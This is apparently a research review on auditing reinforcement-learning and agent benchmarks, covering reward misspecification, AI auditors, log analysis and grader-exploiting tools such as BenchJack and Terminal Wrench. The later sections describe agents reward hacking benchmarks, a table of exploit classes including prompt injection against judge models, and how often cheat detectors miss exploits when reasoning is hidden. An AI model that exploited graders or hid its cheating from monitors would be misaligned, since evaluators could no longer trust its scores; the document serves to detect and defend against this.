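*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives an example in which success is worth 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. This function scores parking above crashing, as it should. But the equation gives q = 5/6, so driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that threshold is one crash every 55 km.

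Knox and colleagues applied this test to the nine published functions. None required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drivers would be acceptable under even the strictest function. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 2,000. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, however, where real-world standards don't apply.

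Researchers could also defend a small crash penalty as a training aid, because an agent that faces a huge penalty early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a competent policy or raise the penalty gradually as the car improves. Their answer is good, and the case for a small penalty is even weaker in evaluation, where the agent isn't learning.

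Knox and colleagues calculated these rewards from the papers' descriptions and from correspondence with the design teams, so they tested the specifications. Running the same two drives in the simulator would also test the code. They point out that the method also works for cost functions.

### Measuring agreement with people

Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q the number they rank in opposite ways, then without ties it equals

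(P − Q)/(P + Q)

The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In a study with 11 practitioners, having the score made them 41% more likely to pick reward functions that trained good agents. The difference was statistically significant, but the group was small and the task was a simple game.

A single coefficient can hide the disagreement that matters most for safety. Suppose the driving example also includes a car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10%. Its expected reward is 4, so the function ranks it above the parked car. A person who finds that crash rate unacceptable would rank the parked car higher. The person and the function agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, which looks respectable despite the disagreement about crashes. Testers should therefore look at each disagreement as well as the coefficient.

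The coefficient also needs many comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the coefficient predicted which reward functions would train the preferred racing agents. It did clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons, but each of the paper's main experiments collected at most 40. The comparisons came from an AI model that agreed with human judges 74% of the time.

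The human judges agreed with one another only 79% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and the judges made mistakes independently, each judge would be wrong about 12% of the time. A reward function that contradicts one person's opinion about sportsmanship may therefore be fine. A few clear cases, such as comparing a crash with a car that stays parked, are better for testing an environment because a disagreement on them almost certainly means that something is wrong.

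### Driving on the wrong side of the road

A recent test of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans, used harmless twins. NAVSIM's original score multiplies penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by a weighted average of progress, distance from danger and comfort. The code also measures whether the car drives in the correct direction, but gives this a weight of zero.

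In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of drives. In each pair, one car followed its lane and the other drove at the same speeds on the wrong side of the road. The wrong-way cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction. The average scores of the two groups differed by 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The result shows that the score doesn't penalize the danger of wrong-way driving until a crash is close. It doesn't show that wrong-way driving usually scores well, because the researchers kept only pairs without collisions. In busy traffic, the collision penalty would often lower its score. The code applies the published weights correctly, so this is a specification error, and comparing two faithful implementations of the score would not have revealed it.

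Such an omission can affect trained agents. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a planner called ReCogDrive-2B from 0.863 to 0.905, but the planner's compliance with driving direction fell from 0.993 to 0.982. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both, so training doesn't always make the unmeasured behaviour worse.

NAVSIM's second version penalizes driving in the wrong direction, but it uses human demonstrations to prevent false alarms. According to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the benchmark ignores a violation if the human driver in the recorded scene committed the same one. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the map labels contain errors and that drivers sometimes have good reason to break a rule, for example to pass a stationary obstacle.

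Excusing an agent's violation when the human driver committed the same one is sensible if the drivers were careful, but this filter treats whatever they did as acceptable. If a driver drifted into the oncoming lane through inattention, an agent can do so in that scene without penalty. Reviewing the scenes where the filter applies would show whether the driver had a good reason for each violation.

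The filter also needed a fix. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the fix separately from later ones. *WA-JEPA* (2026) describes the corrected code as recalculating the combined scores after applying the filter, which suggests that the earlier code did not. A tester could check this by submitting the human driver's own path as the agent's. The filter should then cancel every violation, so any remaining penalty would reveal a fault.

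### Demonstrators who think like the designers

People who write an environment often write its demonstrations too, and can easily make the same mistake in both. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes tasks that don't tell the agent where to save a file, although the grader expects it in a particular place. The task author's reference solution would pass because the author knows where the file should go, but an agent that does the work correctly and saves the file elsewhere fails. If the file is a safety report, the grader could record the apparently missing report as unsafe behaviour.

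Authors also tend to demonstrate the situations they had in mind when they wrote the rules. The designers of the grid forgot that the vase mattered, so they would be unlikely to demonstrate a robot breaking it. A larger number of demonstrations from the same people doesn't solve this. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a fault lies in a situation that none of them would ever try, and that otherwise each demonstration reaches it with probability 0.02. The chance of missing it is

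0.3 + 0.7 × 0.98ⁿ

After 50 demonstrations this is about 55%, and it never falls below 30%, however many they add.

Watching trained agents has a similar limitation. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved well. This can remove obvious flaws, but the designers saw only what their agents happened to do and judged it by their own standards. A different algorithm or a longer training run could produce behaviour they never saw.

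Demonstrations are therefore better when they involve people who didn't write the rules. For a hospital simulator, nurses could receive the task description without the cost function and act out behavior they would never accept from a colleague. Experienced users may share some of the designers' assumptions, so it helps to also ask people with different jobs. Developers can also turn an exploit found by an AI agent into a demonstration and rerun it after every change to check that the environment still flags it.

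Outsiders will sometimes disagree with the designers because they want different things. A delivery company may accept a robot that brushes past furniture, while the owner of the furniture may not. Testing cannot settle this kind of disagreement, so when a demonstration reveals one, the designers need to decide which behavior to accept and document their decision.

It is unclear how many specification errors independent demonstrators would find. Chen measured how well known answers catch faults in a grader's code, but there seems to be no similar measurement for missing rules. Researchers could test this by deleting rules from a finished safety specification and asking people who haven't seen it to demonstrate unacceptable behaviour. The share of deleted rules that their examples expose would be a direct estimate of how well the method works.

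## Searching for faults with AI auditors and by reading logs

A language model can also check evaluation tasks that it didn't write. It can compare a task's instructions, grader and reference solution in a few minutes, and few people would do that for hundreds of tasks. Several research groups built such auditors in 2026. Some look for unfair or impossible tasks, and others try to get full marks without doing the work.

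### Comparing the parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, an auditor from April. For each task, a language model reads the agent's instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment's configuration. Following a single prompt with six phases, the model works out what the task asks for, checks the four parts against each other, and merges findings that a single fix would remove. BenchGuard also runs simple automatic checks, but it doesn't run the task. It can also read a program that an agent wrote for the task, which sometimes exposes a hidden assumption.

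BenchGuard sorts its findings into four categories with 14 subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| **Reference solution** | Wrong method, wrong data, wrong output format |
| **Grader** | Bias towards one solution, mismatch with the instruction, valid formats rejected, wrong tolerance, randomness ignored |
| **Instruction** | Missing information, contradiction, impossible task |
| **Environment** | Missing software, wrong file paths, insufficient resources |

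Each finding cites specific lines of code or text, and an expert then decides whether the fault is real. The model also gives each finding a confidence score, but nobody has calibrated these scores.

In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Several rounds of expert review had missed them. One instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Another required drugs to be written in chemical notation, but the grader checked for their ordinary names, so it would reject a correct answer.

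We can't use these 12 faults to estimate what share of faults BenchGuard catches, because the audit itself found them. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, fixing 24 issues. Five models together found 20 of these (83%), while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 (54%). The five audits cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes.

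They also produced 383 findings across the 50 tasks, including duplicates, of which 111 at least partly matched an expert's revision. Tu and colleagues reviewed the other 272 in less than an hour and judged 24 to be strong candidates for further faults. These 24 represented five distinct cases.

On the tasks that the experts had revised, 39% of Opus 4.6's findings matched a revision exactly and 68% matched at least partly. These are the closest figures BenchGuard gives to precision against expert review, but they probably understate the true precision, because a finding that matches no revision may still be correct. For example, all five models noticed that a reference solution silently dropped two samples, an error the experts had not corrected.

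The results provide little evidence of how well BenchGuard finds bugs in an environment's code. Of the 36 known issues in the two benchmarks, 28 concern instructions, seven concern reference solutions, one is in a grading script, and none is in the environment. Some of this imbalance arises because BenchGuard uses the instruction category when two categories fit. Still, a tool that finds vague wording could miss a dead contact sensor.

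### An audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their tool from May, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses two agents. The first downloads a benchmark's code and data and lists each task's files in a standard format. The second inspects those files with shell commands and reports issues with the instruction, environment or grading. In static mode it reads only the task's definition, while in trajectory mode it also reads recorded runs and test results.

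An issue counts as major if even experienced developers could not work out from the prompt what would pass the tests. The static audit found at least one major issue in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. Human reviewers examined 56 of these findings and agreed fully with 73% and at least partly with 91%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for full agreement is wide, from about 60% to 83%. Agreement was higher for 25 findings from trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified, where reviewers agreed fully with 92% and at least partly with 96%.

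Terminal-Bench 2 provides a more independent check. Its maintainers had proposed fixes for 21 issues without seeing the audit. Auto Benchmark Audit found 14 of the issues exactly and three partly, without looking at the proposed fixes. With Opus 4.6 as the auditor, it found 15 of BIXBench's 24 issues, compared with BenchGuard's 13. That difference is too small to show that either tool is better.

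Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of major issues, at 42.2% of tasks, but five of the 22 benchmarks in this group account for 59% of the flagged tasks. In OS-Harm, which tests the safety of agents that operate computers, the audit flagged only 8 of 110 tasks. The 42.2% rate is therefore a poor guide to agent-safety benchmarks.

Removing tasks with issues changed some model rankings and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These increases are hard to interpret because removing any task that agents usually fail raises the average, even if the task is merely difficult. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and an auditor wrongly removes ten of its failures, its score rises from 60% to 67%. In trajectory mode, the auditor can see which runs failed, so it might find fault with those tasks more readily. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues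 report a statistical test as evidence against this explanation. Repairing the tasks and rerunning the agents would be more convincing.

The audit has two gaps that matter for safety. It excludes simulated robots because its criteria don't cover physics, so it could not have found the bugs in Ant or Pusher. It also judges one task at a time. It found no major issues in the 114 phone company tasks in tau2-bench, although the tool that adds mobile data doesn't check whether the line is active. No reference solution triggers that fault, so an auditor could easily judge every task fair and still miss it.

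### Situations that a benchmark leaves out

Even if every task is fair, a safety benchmark can omit situations in which agents do harm. SafeAudit, built by Chen and colleagues, looks for such omissions in tests of tool use. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that a user might need, along with ways each could go wrong. It then turns them into 500 test cases for each environment. In one case, the agent replied to the correct invoice but took the payment link from a different email.

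SafeAudit also determines which of its cases the existing benchmark already covers. For each of the benchmark's test cases, a model writes a rule that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour. SafeAudit selects a small set of these rules, a person removes duplicates, and the remaining rules are added to the agent's instructions one at a time. The uncovered rate is the share of SafeAudit's cases in which the agent still behaves unsafely with all the rules in place.

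With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the rate ranged from 12.8% to 78.0% across 12 environments from three benchmarks. The paper's headline figure of more than 20% doesn't apply to AgentHarm, where none of the three main models exceeded 20% in any environment, or to GPT-5, which ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% in the five environments where the researchers tested it.

SafeAudit's rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In a health environment, it was 69.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.4% for GPT-5. If a weak model ignores a rule that clearly covers a case, SafeAudit still counts the case as a gap in the benchmark. The judge model is also only 91.5% accurate, so its mistakes could account for some of GPT-5's unsafe cases. SafeAudit is good for finding new test cases, but its percentages don't measure the share of dangers a benchmark misses.

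### Attacking the grader

BenchJack, from May, tries to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without solving any tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. A coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles anything an evaluated agent can influence. It then searches for eight classes of flaw, and finally builds and runs an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

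| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| **Isolation failure** | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| **Answers shipped with the test** | The agent can reach the solution |
| **Remote code execution** | The grader runs material that the agent controls |
| **Prompt injection** | The agent's output can influence a judge model's instructions |
| **Weak string matching** | Text can pass without being a correct answer |
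| **Evaluation logic gaps** | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| **Trusting untrusted output** | The grader relies on results that the agent can change |
| **Excessive permissions** | The agent has access that it doesn't need |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench, its exploits passed nearly every task. These exploits are stronger evidence than written findings because the benchmarks' own graders scored them as passes.

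A second coding agent then tried to patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it searched again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others mostly had deeper design problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks was below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks, and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a different attacker might still find some.

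In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits specific to individual tasks. They told agents to pass the tests without solving the task as intended, and ran more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. A second round of attacks, automated classification and manual spot checks left 331 exploitable environments, or about 18%. The most common exploit was a program that passed every test but did nothing useful.

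Several of these projects examined the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, with very different results:

| Audit | What it looked for | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto Benchmark Audit, static mode** | Major issues | 5 |
| **Terminal Wrench** | Exploits specific to a task | 14 |
| **BenchJack** | Any exploit | nearly all |

A task can have clear instructions and a fair test but still run in an environment where the agent can tamper with the result. An auditor that only checks whether a good solution would pass may miss this. The maintainers have since revised 28 of the tasks for version 2.1, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants its own loopholes in the new version.

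### Exploitable doesn't mean exploited

BenchJack's results don't show that past scores were false. Its exploit passed nearly every task on SWE-bench Verified, but when CAISI checked runs on that benchmark by models that are no longer new, it confirmed successful cheating in only seven of 2,490.

BenchJack reads the grader's code and has instructions to break the grader, so it is far more likely than an ordinary agent to find and exploit a flaw. Even agents with such instructions don't always cheat. In Terminal Wrench's second round, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts, compared with 38 of 2,163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

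Some published scores were inflated. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Roughly a quarter of its correct answers were copied from the official fixes in the project's history. When a benchmark is exploitable, the runs behind a score are worth checking because they are the only way to find out whether the model cheated.

### What the logs show

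In their May paper, Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation requires log analysis, meaning the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. The final result can be particularly misleading about safety. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent system can return a correct, harmless answer after accessing resources without permission, and that most safety benchmarks score only final outputs or states.

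Their method has four steps. Analysts first decide what they want to judge from the logs, such as ability or safety. They then check that the logs contain everything they need, including the agent's full instructions. Next they write criteria for labelling the runs and compare the labels with human judgements. Finally, they relate the labels to the results. If agents tried to cheat only in runs that failed, for instance, the cheating didn't inflate the score.

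Reading logs has changed several conclusions:

| Evaluation | What the score suggested | What the logs showed |
|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench, airline** | Agents reliably completed 20.8% of tasks | Half the tasks were faulty, and agents reliably completed 40.0% of the rest |
| **CORE-Bench** | Claude Opus 4.5 often got numerical answers wrong | The grader was too strict, which lowered measured accuracy by 17% |
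| **HCAST** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weaker at software tasks than it really was | A scoring bug lowered its result by 16% |
| **A UK AISI cyber test** | Models lacked hacking skills | Some runs failed because the models refused or stopped engaging |

The last case matters most for safety. A model that refuses to hack may still be able to, and someone who removes its safeguards may discover how capable it is. An evaluator who saw only the failures could wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

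The τ-bench figures measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. They imply a success rate of about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks, so excluding them was bound to nearly double the average. The result therefore depends on whether those tasks were faulty. Kirgis and colleagues first looked at tasks that almost every agent failed, which could have biased them towards excluding hard tasks. But a separate team, which corrected τ-bench's tasks in a project called SABER, had flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. This is good evidence that most of the exclusions were justified.

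Reading logs can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally reliable on τ-bench, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer pressed for an exception. This comparison uses only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Long logs usually require AI judges, which make many mistakes. GPT-5 identified 23 of the 25 τ-bench tasks that people had judged faulty, but it also flagged 12 others, for a precision of 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 24 and wrongly flagged nine, for a precision of 73%. These judges would be useful for choosing which tasks a person should check, but not for excluding tasks automatically.

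Cheating is also harder to detect if the log omits the agent's reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues set a judge's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. The judge caught 82% of exploits when given the complete log, but only 44% when given just the agent's actions and their results. It would probably catch fewer than 82% in ordinary use, because the complete logs included the instruction to cheat, as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains.

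Even a 5% false alarm rate creates a lot of work when cheating is rare. If 2% of runs contain an exploit and the judge catches 44% of those runs, only about 15% of its flags will be correct.

### Shared blind spots

An AI auditor may have the same blind spots as the agents it helps to evaluate. If both interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way, the agent will pass and the auditor will find nothing wrong. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the related objection that using AI judges to analyse logs just shifts the problems of agent evaluation to the judges.

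They reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. An auditor also often has information that the agent lacks, such as the reference solution and the grading code, so it can notice that two files are inconsistent even if it could not have solved the task. BenchJack's exploits depend even less on the auditor's judgement, because anyone can run them and check the score.

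These replies are convincing about the faults that auditors report, but they don't address the faults that auditors miss. BenchGuard's results on BIXBench suggest that different models tend to miss the same ones. If the five models' misses had been independent, all five would have missed about one of the 24 issues (5%). Instead, all five failed to exactly identify four of them. The overlap remained even though the models came from three developers. Some issues may be harder for everyone, including people, because they depend on specialist conventions.

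Using several models still helps a lot, since the best one alone missed 11. Their strengths also differ. GPT-5.4 was the only model to report graders biased towards one solution, and Opus 4.6 was the only one to identify contaminated test data in ScienceAgentBench.

The overlap is more worrying when the same model attacks and repairs a benchmark, as in BenchJack's experiments, where both agents used Claude Code. If both agents miss an exploit, the benchmark will appear secure. A final attack by a different model or a human security expert would be a better test than another round with the same model.

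Researchers could learn more about what AI auditors miss by putting known bugs into a simulator, a tool and a grader, then giving the code to several AI auditors and to human reviewers. If the models all missed bugs that people found easily, the objection would be right. The test should include silent faults, such as a cost that is always zero, because BenchGuard has so far found faults mostly in instructions.
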